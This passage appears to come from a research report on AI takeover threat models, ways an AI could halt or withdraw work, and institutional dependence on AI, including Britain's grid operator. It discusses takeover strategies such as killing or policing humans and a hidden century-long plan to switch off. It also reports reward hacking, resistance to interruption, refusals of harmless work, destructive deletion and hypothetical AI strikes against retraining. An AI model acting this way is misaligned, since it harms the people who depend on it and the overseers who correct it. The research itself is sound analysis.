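Their examples strongly support the claim that slight care would rarely lead to a wonderful future, but they are less convincing as evidence that everyone would die. People stuck with the values of the 2020s would still be alive and might have hospitals. However, the more particular an AI is about what humans should be like, the less likely it is to let them rebuild as they choose.

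A commenter under the original post asked whether today's language models, which seem to care about people more than a little, count as evidence against Soares's view. Soares answered that a model can predict how a caring person would sound without caring itself. Even if it did care about something, he would expect that goal to diverge from human welfare once the AI was powerful enough to pursue it to extremes. The commenter replied that companies also train these models to favour some kinds of answer over others, which is at least a sort of valuing. The output of current models could not settle the disagreement.

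### Putting numbers on survival

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, tries to estimate from these arguments how many people now living would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

He starts with industrial expansion, and gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. Even if they do, he gives about a 20 per cent chance that it isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing each other, or never get round to it. That leaves a chance of 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70 per cent, that the AIs have the motivation and it is enough.

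Two adjustments lower the risk slightly. Greenblatt gives a 30 per cent chance that the AIs care much more, which cuts the 20 per cent to 15, and some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He then adds two other ways people could die.

| Cause of death | Greenblatt's estimate of deaths | Chance of extinction |
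|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if expansion hasn't killed everyone | 5% |

The last column adds up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects an average of 35 per cent of people to die, which adds about 25 points. The total is about 50 per cent of people "in expectation", meaning the average over all the outcomes, weighted by their chances. The outcomes range from nearly everyone surviving to nobody surviving, so he isn't predicting that half of humanity would die.

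The estimate that matters most is Greenblatt's 85 per cent chance that AIs would care at least a little, which he says he ran out of time to defend in detail. One reader who accepted the structure of his argument put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and mostly because aliens might offer AIs something in return for human survival. If the figure were 12.5 per cent and nothing else changed, a small motivation would save people in only about one case in nine.

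A sharper objection, made in the replies to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is that an AI that cared slightly about people might still prefer another galaxy to keeping them alive, even if that galaxy was only a billionth of what it owned. In the same way, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples.

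Greenblatt answered that by slight care he means a willingness to make small sacrifices when they come up. He thinks even fairly strict utilitarians wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. He concedes that an AI caring only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would not make such sacrifices. The same commenter thought that human caring, in which people give up a small *share* of whatever they have, was a poor model of an AI trained by trial and error.

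The reader who gave the lower odds illustrates the disagreement with made-up numbers. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Eight billion lives are then worth eight million stars, so the AI would give up the Solar System to keep everyone alive but would kill them all for a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Even if sparing people means giving up only a billionth of the universe, the AI's choice also depends on whether it weighs that loss as a fraction of the universe or as a whole galaxy.

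Soares and Yudkowsky would put the odds of survival much lower than Greenblatt does. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, though they don't claim to be certain. They compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

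### Alive is not the same as free

People who survive by Greenblatt's definition might not be able to rebuild anything. He doesn't count a person as dead if an AI scans their brain and runs it on a computer, provided they agree to this or would agree on reflection. Rewiring someone into a very different person without their informed consent does count as death. A takeover causes extinction, by his definition, only if every human in the universe dies because of it within 300 years.

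An AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so in several ways, some using far more of its resources than others. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of them. Keeping people's bodies alive in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take less, and keeping people only as uploads (scanned minds) might take about a trillionth. An AI with barely enough goodwill to act would therefore be drawn to the options that leave people with the least. Even people who survived in a sealed shelter couldn't do the work of rebuilding, such as reopening a copper mine.

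To rebuild, survivors would need a habitable planet with its farmland and mines, and an AI that lets them use it. None of the numbers above measures the chance that people survive and have both, but it must be lower than the chance of survival alone, perhaps much lower.

Greenblatt's figures also can't be used directly in the chain of conditions as the chance of survival given the loss of AI, because they assume a takeover and AI could be lost without one. If an obedient AI halts because of a bad update, it can't boil the oceans, and people face only the consequences of doing without it. His estimate applies best to AIs that take control and then ignore people. If an AI took over and later departed, the killing would mostly happen before it left, including while it was building the ships.

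### Killing, policing or ignoring possible rivals

Besides living on resources the AI wants, people could also be a threat to it. Soares points out that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another. People alone might stand no chance against the first, but the second might compete with it for everything it wants. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to secure all its infrastructure against whatever they built next. He also doubts that monitoring people would be easier than killing them, since they would try to evade it.

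The easiest alternative is to ignore people. One commenter argues that a superintelligence would be much better than people at building the next one, so it should worry more about the AIs it builds than about any that people build. This argument has some merit if the AI is far ahead, because a second AI built on Earth a century later couldn't easily catch one that had already spread to a thousand stars. But as someone else replied, an AI can have more than one problem at a time, and a rival might still take the Sun and everything the first AI had left near it.

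An AI could probably spare the energy to police people. Another commenter under the post says that several superintelligent AI police for every human would not use much more energy than the humans' own metabolism. This assumes very efficient AI, but the AI could power even inefficient police. If each of eight billion people had a guard that drew 10 kilowatts, about as much as a large AI server does today, the guards would use 80 terawatts. That is four times as much as humanity uses, but only about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output. The guards could also run the power and water systems of whatever settlement the AI allowed people to have.

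However, guards can fail. An AI would prefer policing people to killing them only if

v > c + pL − k

where v is the value it places on keeping people alive, c is the cost of the guards, p is the chance that a rival gets past them, L is how much the AI would then lose, and k is the cost of killing everyone, including the risk that the attempt goes wrong. All but p are fractions of the AI's total resources.

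Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could get p below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If a rival would take everything, so that L is 1, the remaining risk could still mean an expected loss of up to a billionth of what the AI has, about 5,000 times the resources needed to run the guards in the example. The main drawback of policing is therefore the chance of a mistake, and the expected loss from one would fall as the AI spread out and had less to lose on Earth.

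For a completely indifferent AI, v is zero. Even if policing people took few resources, such an AI would choose it over killing them only if killing took more. Killing might take more, because the AI would have to reach every submarine and mountain village, and people would fight back. But if v is even a billionth, the AI would probably choose policing. The rival-AI argument therefore depends on whether an AI would care about people slightly, which Christiano and Soares also disagree about.

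An AI has the strongest reason to kill people early on, when p is high and it is still weak. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a "young AI", somewhat more capable than most people but not yet superintelligent, that has just escaped from its makers. In their rough model, 100 teams are all within two years of building such a system, so on average a new one appears every week. The young AI has no time to design a sophisticated police force, so it might start a nuclear war or release a simple bioweapon to stop the other teams. They think that if it survived long enough to master more advanced technology, it could probably take over without killing anyone.

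A commenter under Soares's post suggests that an AI could also destroy human technology but leave people alive, since eight billion people without technology wouldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. But the commenter adds that most of them depend on global supply chains to survive, so for them the result might be just as bad as being killed. Another commenter thinks an AI could take everyone's GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. This would be far less destructive. In 1990, countries ran power grids, waterworks and hospitals without chips that could train a modern AI, although their equipment and staff were set up to work without them.

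Confiscation would have to continue, because people who had made chips before could learn to make them again. An AI that planned to go elsewhere would have to leave something behind to stop them.

### The guard left behind

Turchin and Denkenberger briefly consider an AI that takes over and then "ignores humanity". It moves its activity away from people, probably into space, but leaves behind an "AI nanny" that stops them from building new AIs or space weapons. The departure is only partial, and the part of the AI that stays on Earth isn't there to help people.

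Turchin and Denkenberger think people could live fairly normally alongside an indifferent AI, though they would lose their potential future among the stars. But they think the arrangement could also turn deadly. The AI's engineering projects might shade the Earth, or its starships might expose it to radiation. If people tried to build a second AI or attack a Dyson sphere, the first AI would stop being indifferent and would probably sterilise the planet. It might even do so in advance if it thought people posed even the slightest threat.

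People would also be less able to protect themselves from other dangers. Turchin and Denkenberger worry most about synthetic biology, the design and construction of new organisms, which could allow a small group to create a pandemic. They had hoped that AI would help to control that risk. A guard that banned new AI would remove this defence but leave the laboratories open, unless it saw them as a threat to itself.

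They also mention asteroids, which people confined to the Earth would find hard to deflect. A guard would have good reason to forbid deflection, since a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards something else. NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a probe into it, without help from advanced AI. Asteroids are a much less urgent danger than engineered disease, though. Those a kilometre across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and those as large as the one that wiped out the dinosaurs hit about once every 100 million.

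How much ordinary technology people kept would depend on how the guard worked. A guard that could inspect every computation might let people have as many computers as they liked and intervene only when someone began to train a dangerous AI. A cruder one might destroy every advanced chip factory, leaving people with older electronics for as long as the guard lasted. Inspection would be far better for people, but an indifferent AI would choose whichever method took less effort and was more reliable.

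A guard could also make a loss permanent. People who had lost their AI could otherwise eventually build another, given enough time and the right industries, but a guard might keep them from ever regaining AI or spaceflight, even after they had recovered everything else. That could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

Turchin and Denkenberger suggest persuading the AI that preserving humanity has some small positive value for it. If that worked before the AI left, it might leave behind a guard that tolerated people and perhaps stopped an occasional asteroid. If it failed, the imaginary country might one day start building a chip factory for its waterworks, and the guard would have to judge whether the chips were really for chlorine pumps. Because the guard would place no value on people, it would lose nothing by assuming that they weren't.

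## How an AI could halt or withdraw its work

An AI can endanger people by ignoring them for as long as it keeps running, or by serving them well and then stopping. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists five ways in which a transformative AI (TAI) could ruin humanity after taking over, and the fifth is "The TAI Stops Working". A TAI would let machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help.

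In this scenario, the AI has replaced human-built machines with robot factories and specialised computers that only it can operate or maintain, and people no longer understand the technology. When the AI stops, at a moment called t_stop, people have to rebuild what they can with their own hands and minds, perhaps in the middle of violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner think that whether this would threaten humanity's existence depends on the state of the world at t_stop. An AI that stopped at the moment it took over would do no harm, since people would still be running nearly everything.

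### What people could run on their own

Growiec and Prettner describe the economy with a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs:

Y = F(X, S)

Y is output. X is "hardware", everything that performs physical action, such as machines, computers and human muscle. S is "software", everything that tells the hardware what to do, including human thought and computer programs. Hardware and software are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Once transformative AI exists, human thought and digital software can replace each other, and S is their sum. If the AI stops, only the human part of S is left.

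How far output would fall depends on how strictly the economy needs both inputs. As an invented example that isn't from the paper, suppose that X and S both equal 1 before the AI stops, and that people supply 5 per cent of S. When the AI stops, S falls to 0.05.

| | Inputs needed in fixed proportion: Y = min(X, S) | More flexible inputs: Y = √(X × S) |
|---|---|---|
| All the hardware still works | 5% of previous output | 22% |
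| Half the hardware is also unusable | 5% | 16% |

In the fixed-proportion case, losing half the hardware makes no difference, because people can direct only a twentieth of it. This case is probably closer to the truth in the first few days, when a pump that needs instructions from the AI doesn't work without them. Given more time, people could switch to machines that need less direction, and output might recover towards the figures on the right.

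If output fell to 5 per cent of its previous level, a country that AI had made twenty times as rich would, in theory, only return to its old income. At the growth rates of 20 to 30 per cent a year that Growiec and Prettner consider plausible, becoming that rich would take roughly 11 to 16 years. However, the remaining output might be the wrong goods, such as plenty of satellite parts and very little bread. The example also assumes that people think as productively as before, which is optimistic if they no longer understand the technology around them.

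The paper also calculates how long humanity would have to survive for a benevolent planner to accept very fast growth that ended in extinction on a known date. If a stop were certain to kill everyone, t_stop would be such a date. With growth of 30 per cent a year and a 3 per cent discount on the future, a planner who was fairly cautious about risk would accept this only if extinction were at least 196 years away. A somewhat less cautious planner would accept 42 years. In reality, nobody would know the date in advance.

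### Bugs and endless loops

Turchin and Denkenberger expect late-stage halting to be unlikely, but they give the longest list of possible causes. The simplest is a bug, which requires no motive. Radioactive decay could flip a bit in the description of the AI's goal, or a mistake by its first programmers could lie dormant for decades. As the system grew, it would have too many possible states to test them all. Turchin and Denkenberger hope that a superhuman AI would build itself a good "safe mode".

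They also cite the mathematician Alan Turing's halting problem as a reason why nobody could predict whether an AI would halt. This overstates Turing's result, which is that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Engineers can still prove that a particular program will keep running, and often do, although such a proof doesn't cover outside interruptions such as a power cut.

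An AI caught in an endless loop looks from the outside as if it has halted. This happens to current models. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 tasks designed to trap models in loops, including long divisions, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. One small open model looped on 62 per cent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, looped on about 5 per cent when they reasoned before answering, and on none of the problems from an ordinary mathematics competition. A loop in a model's reasoning typically begins when the model gets stuck on a problem. It writes "But" or "Wait" more and more often, restates the same ideas in different words, and then starts repeating itself exactly. Each repetition makes the next more likely, because the model bases what it writes on what it has just written.

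Long tasks bring another kind of breakdown. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models through 23,392 attempts at tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to more than two hours. They looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops working coherently and uses its tools haphazardly. To detect one, they took the agent's last five tool calls and calculated their entropy,

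H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the calls that went to each tool. H is zero if the agent used one tool five times and highest if it used five different tools. A sudden jump to a high value counted as a meltdown. The rate reached 19 per cent, and it was highest among the strongest models, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to their more ambitious plans. The measure would miss an agent that made the same call for ever, so it may undercount the breakdowns most like halting.

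Both kinds of failure usually end only one conversation or task. An ordinary program can detect that a model is repeating itself, shut it down and start a fresh copy. A bug would stop the imaginary country's waterworks for good only if the restart also failed.

### Updates that go wrong

To improve itself, an AI may have to stop the old version of its code and start a new one. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that the AI could lose control of its surroundings during the restart, and that each rewrite could add new bugs.

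AI systems don't yet rewrite themselves on this scale, but some experiments let a model influence its own training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its attempts agreed on. Its accuracy improved at first, but then it learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right. Its reward rose sharply while its accuracy on new problems collapsed.

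*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure in a more conventional training run. The training score stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on unseen questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. About 300 steps later, the training score collapsed too. The engineers thought the model was running out of room for its answers and doubled the maximum length, but the score collapsed again because the fault was in the reward.

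In both cases the model got worse while its training score looked good. A self-improving AI that relied on a similar score could approve a successor that didn't work. Engineers today can usually go back to a saved version, but that would fail if the AI had already rebuilt the power stations so that only the new version could run them.

### Reward without work

An AI may also find a way to get its reward without doing the job. Turchin and Denkenberger think that an AI that hacked its own reward might stop acting on the outside world, like a drug addict. It might also build more and more memory to store an ever larger reward number, which would be worse for everyone nearby. They cite Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could invent and revise its own rules. One rule was getting itself credited with other rules' discoveries, but the program's creator, Douglas Lenat, put some of the code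 out of the rules' reach and carried on. Turchin and Denkenberger's claim that a self-replicating rule "killed" Eurisko is therefore too strong.

This kind of halting requires the AI to want the reward itself more than the work the reward was meant to encourage. Current models that hack their rewards mostly keep working. In one training run in *Maco-RL* (2026), an agent kept submitting code but copied leaked solutions in 12 per cent of its attempts at a set of coding tasks, and in 43 per cent of the attempts that earned a reward.

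*Learning to Present* (2026) describes an agent that came much closer to halting. Researchers were training it to make slide presentations, and one of its tools reviewed the slides and always reported success. The agent eventually did almost nothing except call that tool. Its average reward was −0.93 early in training and rose to about −0.1 once it behaved this way. These figures suggest that the agent stopped doing the job because real attempts had been scoring well below zero and doing nothing useful scored higher.

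Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a more general version of this for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfectly intelligent agent that no real computer could run. They define death as the point at which the agent permanently stops observing and acting. It then collects no reward, so the value of being dead is zero. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if all its possible rewards are positive, and seek death if they are all negative, because zero is then the best score available.

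For example, suppose an AI runs a waterworks and expects the water to be safe for 95 of the next 100 hours. If it scores +1 for each safe hour and 0 otherwise, running is worth 95 and stopping is worth 0. If it scores 0 for each safe hour and −1 otherwise, running is worth −5 and stopping is still worth 0. Both scales rank the ways of running the waterworks in the same order, and differ only in whether switching off is better than running. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) makes the related point that AIXI would probably end itself if its training had led it to expect the maximum reward forever afterwards.

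Growiec and Prettner similarly suggest that an AI might expect negative utility in future and "optimally switch off". But this makes sense only if the AI disregards what happens after it shuts down. An AI that cared about the water itself would count the hours of unsafe water after its departure, and so would expect switching off to make matters worse. To switch off for people's sake, it would have to believe that they would do better without it. Designers could also assign a very low score to being switched off. Experiments so far mostly raise the opposite worry. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that AI agents have resisted interruption in a series of controlled studies.

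AIXI would also be a poor judge of its own chance of halting. Martin and colleagues show that when it has to learn about its environment, it becomes ever more certain that it will survive on its current course, even if that course is dangerous, because it can never observe its own death. People who rely on an AI could make a similar mistake if they took twenty years without a halt as proof that the AI couldn't halt.

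### Reasoning to a standstill

Turchin and Denkenberger's list of causes includes "philosophical landmines", ideas that might stop an AI that thought about them. The AI might reason, as David Hume did, that no observed fact can prove what anyone ought to do, and conclude that its goals are arbitrary. It might decide that an infinite universe contains the same infinite amount of good whatever it does, or that it doesn't really exist itself. It might also stop because it has finished the task it was built for.

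Hume's argument would stop an AI only if the AI wanted to limit itself to goals it could prove correct. This seems an unusual thing to want. Philosophy students learn the same argument in their first year and continue to pursue their goals. Turchin and Denkenberger think the danger is greatest for an AI that can change its own goals. This is reasonable, because such an AI could act on its doubts.

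The clearest record of an AI reasoning its way to a stop comes from *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which language models ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that its stock had arrived because the delivery date had come, but the stock had not yet arrived and the machine stayed empty. The model also misread the rules to mean that ten days without sales counted as failure. It announced that it was closing the business, then discovered that it was still paying the fee and reported this to the FBI as a crime. When it received an automatic message to continue its mission, it refused, saying "The business is dead". Later it replied only with a note about its own "complete silence", and its last reply was blank.

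The model stopped because of a mistake about a parcel, although it had the best average results of any model in the test. The business still had most of its money, and waiting a few hours for the delivery would have solved the problem. In another run, OpenAI's o3-mini stopped calling its tools correctly and produced about 1,300 messages saying it was moving to the next day, without ever doing so.

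These models are old, but newer ones still perform poorly at this work. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on running 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse, and four did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules. This suggests that a decent fallback would be easy to write, at least for vending machines.

A fault in a model can produce text that reads like a decision to stop. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* (2025) reported that, in 2025, Google's Gemini responded to a user with "I quit" after failing at a coding task, along with a statement that it was deleting the whole project. In another case, its output described it as a disgrace to its profession, family, species, planet and universe. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) reported that Logan Kilpatrick, who worked on Gemini at Google, called this an "annoying infinite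 looping bug". The deletion is the more serious part, because an AI that destroyed its work before stopping would leave people with less to rebuild from than one that simply crashed.

### Would every AI stop at once?

A country with several AI suppliers has some protection. Suppose there are three, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being down on any given day. If their failures are independent, all three will be down together about once every 2.7 million years. Now add a 1-in-100,000 daily chance of a fault that affects all three. They will then all go down about once every 270 years. In general, for *n* suppliers,

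P(all stop) ≈ c + pⁿ

where p is each supplier's own chance of failure and c is the chance of a shared cause, both small. Adding suppliers reduces pⁿ but does nothing about c.

Running many copies of one model helps against broken hardware and bad luck. The loops and meltdowns described above depended largely on what a particular copy was doing, so thousands of copies doing different jobs wouldn't all fail at once. But the copies share every flaw in the model, and one update can reach them all. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of AI research agents, found in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for untrusted code that needed a malware check. It refused to edit them and made no progress. A short explanation in the instructions fixed the problem, but someone had to write it.

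Models from different companies tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, share more errors. It also found that more accurate models share more errors, even across companies. If that continued, the most accurate systems might be the most likely to fail together.

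Choosing a more varied group of models makes its majority vote slightly more accurate. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well their answers to open-ended questions compressed together, since text with a shared structure compresses better. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those that were more varied by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable but less varied groups.

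All three studies are about wrong answers, not systems that stop. They are most relevant to halts caused by bad reasoning, because an argument or false belief that stopped one model might well stop the others. They are of little use for understanding crashes, where the shared cause is more likely to be a data centre or software that several companies use.

A takeover by one AI could remove the protection that comes from having many different AIs. Growiec and Prettner expect one AI to end up dominating the others, because software costs almost nothing to copy and small advantages would compound. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that if a single ruling AI halted, everything it controlled would stop too, possibly including brain implants and defences against other AIs. Some of its robots might carry on without supervision, though, which would be especially bad if they were military drones. A less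 centralised system would resist bugs better, but Turchin and Denkenberger think it would be more prone to wars between AIs.

### Refusing to work

On a very small scale, AI models already withdraw from work they could do. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models ways to leave a conversation, such as a tool that ended it. In tests using real conversations between people and chatbots, models left 0.28 to 32 per cent of them, depending on the model and the method. After allowing for errors in the experiment, Ensign and colleagues estimated that the likely rate in real use was 0.06 to 7 per cent. Models left because of abuse and harmful requests, but also because a user had correctly pointed out a mistake. Anthropic has given one of its models, Claude Opus 4, a tool for ending conversations as a last resort.

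A model can leave a conversation because of a preference about that conversation alone, without planning to stop work in general. Another copy will answer the next user.

An AI may also refuse a task because it values something else more. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to balance honesty, confidentiality and completing the task. One concluded that any answer would either be false or reveal a colleague's private business, so it gave none and let the task fail. Only a few agents did this. Training can also produce refusals that aren't based on principle. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to turn down harmless requests because the scoring rewarded refusal.

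A strike would need much more. The AI would have to want something people could give it, such as more computing power or a promise not to retrain it, and expect them to give in. Its copies would have to act together, which is becoming easier to imagine. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused to take part. The AI would also have to stop engineers from replacing it with an older, more compliant version. If it could do all this, its bargaining position would be very strong, because it wouldn't lose wages as human strikers do, and if it kept its own power stations running, it could wait much longer than a city can go without water.

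An AI could permanently refuse to work without demanding anything, if it preferred other uses of its time and could prevent people from changing its mind.

### A century of service, then silence

Stock doesn't believe in AI doomsday scenarios, but he describes how a superintelligence would get rid of humanity if it wanted to. It would be extremely helpful for 100 years, driving the cars, running the factories, preparing the food, ending poverty, and becoming people's teacher, friend and lover. Then, without warning, it would switch itself off everywhere. Stock reckons most people would die within months. The AI would eventually restart, hunt down the survivors, and take over a world whose machines were almost undamaged.

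The AI in this story must want people gone, which is a stronger motive than indifference. Stock says he must also assume that the AI feels no gratitude, is no longer curious about the species that made it, and begrudges people even the small amount of energy they need. It must keep the same goal for a century, through every update, and hide it from anyone who inspects its code. If there are several AIs, they must all agree, because one that stayed could keep many people alive.

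Waiting would be the easy part for an ambitious AI, because a century's delay would lose it only about one part in 55 million of what it could otherwise have, by the earlier estimate of how fast distant galaxies move out of reach.

Switching off is harder to explain. An AI that wanted to survive would have to trust a timer, or a small part of itself left running, to wake it up. It could avoid that risk by staying on and refusing to help, which would be just as deadly for people who depended on it. In Stock's account, the advantage of switching off is that nobody would fight back. People would take the silence for a breakdown and wouldn't know whom to blame, and he doubts that they would smash machines in anger. But even without anger, cold and hungry people would soon do serious damage by breaking into the data centres for the batteries, the copper and the diesel in the backup generators.

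## How institutions come to depend on AI

In Stock's story, people spend a century handing their work to an AI before it goes silent. Real institutions hand work over in smaller steps, and each step makes it harder to go back. The table gives rough guesses for a service like a power grid's control room.

| What has happened | What people would need to go back | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
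| AI gives advice and people do the work | Willingness to do the work less well | Minutes |
| AI does the work and people check it | More people on each shift | Days to weeks |
| The staff who could do the work have left | New staff, and someone to teach them | Months to years |
| The institution has scrapped their equipment and procedures | A new system that people can use | Several years |
| New equipment works only with AI | Different equipment | Ten years or more |

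Whether any of this amounts to dependence is determined by how much time people would have to take over. A power grid can't go without control for even an hour, so it may become dependent on AI while its engineers are still on site, if too few of them are on shift to run it.

### Running Britain's power grid

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match almost exactly at every moment, or equipment starts to disconnect and people lose power. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps them matched, partly through a market called the Balancing Mechanism, in which power stations and batteries offer to produce more or less electricity. Choosing among these offers and sending out instructions is called dispatch, and NESO's engineers used to do much of it by hand.

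Control room staff struggled to keep up as the number of small units grew. Batteries were often cheaper, but instructing one big power station was quicker than instructing dozens of batteries. A battery is "skipped" when the control room accepts a more expensive offer instead. Energy-Storage.news' *UK* covers a letter in which a trade body complained that large batteries had an average skip rate of 80 per cent between November 2022 and May 2023. The trade body blamed old computer systems and manual processes, and put the cost to consumers at about £150 million, or roughly £5 per household.

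Those losses give some idea of how much money is wasted when people still do the job themselves but lack good software, even though service continues.

In December 2023, the control room began using the Open Balancing Platform, which can work out instructions for many small units and send them all at once. According to Modo Energy's *Balancing Mechanism* (2024), this had been an entirely manual process. Energy-Storage.news reported at the launch that engineers choose from lists of units the software has already selected. NESO expected the platform to handle most real-time dispatch by March 2026. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) gives a battery skip rate of 38 per cent for the first half of 2026, down from 49 per cent a year earlier.

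Most of this is conventional optimisation software, not AI, but a control room can come to depend on either in much the same way. NESO has been developing AI with the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind since 2021. It plans to introduce AI advice on scheduling (deciding ahead of time which power stations should be running) between April and June 2027. As of November 2025, engineers were still entering their scheduling decisions into the dispatch software by hand, according to NESO's *Balancing Programme Events 2023*.

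California's grid operator already uses AI agents to review requests to take power stations and lines out of service. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro describes agents that check more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night. Analysts had needed about 40 hours in total to review a day's requests. Khuhro works for the company that built the system, so this is a vendor's account. Human reviewers still make the final decision and can see the evidence behind each recommendation.

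To go back, the operator would need those 40 hours again, a full day's work for five people. That is easy if the five still work there and have nothing more urgent to do, but much harder if they have spent two years on other projects and the number of requests has doubled.

Checking an AI agent's work is also a different job from doing the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise agents receive too much information too quickly to examine it properly, and that they stop paying close attention after approving enough requests. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that, because companies train AI on human feedback, careless approvals could reinforce mistakes in the next model.

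The law may not prevent dependence on AI. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) notes that grid operators must keep human oversight to comply with the European Union's AI Act. This requirement doesn't guarantee that the people overseeing the AI could run the grid without it.

### When the staff and the old machines go

In its early stages, automation can create jobs for the people who understand the system. NESO still has its engineers, and in late 2024 it was training an extra team of full-time dispatch engineers to work around the clock by spring 2025. Better software had made it practical to use more small units, and people were needed to manage them.

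The number of staff might fall later, especially if AI also takes over the checking. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes five or six people, so closing a desk saves five or six salaries. Woodhouse's *The Slow Way* describes "pyramid replacement", in which AI takes entry-level jobs first and then moves up through management. This could be worse for recovery than it looks, because a control room that stopped hiring trainees would keep its experts for years and seem safe until they retired at about the same time with nobody to replace them.

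NESO's plan suggests that training new dispatch engineers takes some months when experienced colleagues can teach them in a working control room. Without those colleagues or a working control room, it would take much longer. Training time doesn't measure how quickly people lose skills while they are still employed.

The next step is to scrap the old equipment. NESO plans to move all scheduling and dispatch to the new platform by March 2027, retire the two main legacy tools that summer, and shut down the rest by the end of 2027. It has promised not to remove any function before its replacement is ready. This protects the grid during the changeover, but afterwards NESO will not have the old system to fall back on if the new one fails.

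The project shows roughly how long it takes to build a dispatch system. NESO's *Balancing programme* dates the strategic review behind it to spring 2022, so the changeover will have taken more than five years if it finishes on time. The platform's budget for the last two years alone is £76.9 million. In an emergency, engineers could build a much cruder system much faster, but they would have to do so during blackouts.

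NESO has good reasons to retire the old systems. They are ageing, hard to connect to anything new, and at risk of failing without continued support. Keeping them as a fallback would also mean making every market change in both the old and new systems. If NESO added 1,000 new batteries to the new platform but not to the old one, the old one would no longer match the actual grid.

### Equipment that people can't run

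Engineers can relieve a bottleneck on the grid by opening and closing switches, so that power takes a different route. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, does this entirely by hand and relies on its engineers' experience. It says that finding the best arrangement manually for every bottleneck is impossible. Even 30 switches, each open or closed, can be arranged in 2³⁰ ways, or about a billion, and checking one a minute would take about 2,000 years. NESO wants software to recommend arrangements, but expects high levels of automation to take many years.

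A country would come to depend on software that finds better arrangements for its power grid once it planned the grid around them. Before then, if the software failed, engineers could go back to good arrangements they had found by hand. But suppose the software lets existing lines carry 20 per cent more power, and the country therefore cancels a new line. If demand then grows to fill the extra capacity, no arrangement that engineers can find by hand will be enough. To stop using the software, the country would have to build the line, which can take more than ten years in Britain, or cut people off.

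Institutions could also come to depend on automation for its speed. Britain's National Energy System Operator plans to test instructions that take effect in under a minute and control less than a megawatt, and whether groups of heat pumps can help balance the grid. These tests may not lead to wider use. But if the grid came to rely on millions of heat pumps and car batteries, each responding within seconds, no control room could hire enough people to direct them. People would then depend on automation, but not necessarily on AI, because a simpler automatic system might still do the job, though badly.

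If its AI scheduling advice isn't ready in time, NESO intends to fall back on a simpler scheduler that follows fixed rules, and to design the connections so that it can swap the AI in later. Engineers could also use the simpler scheduler if the AI disappeared, provided they had kept that scheduler up to date. But NESO describes it as insurance against the AI arriving late, and once the AI worked, NESO would be tempted to stop paying for the fallback.

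### Why they keep going

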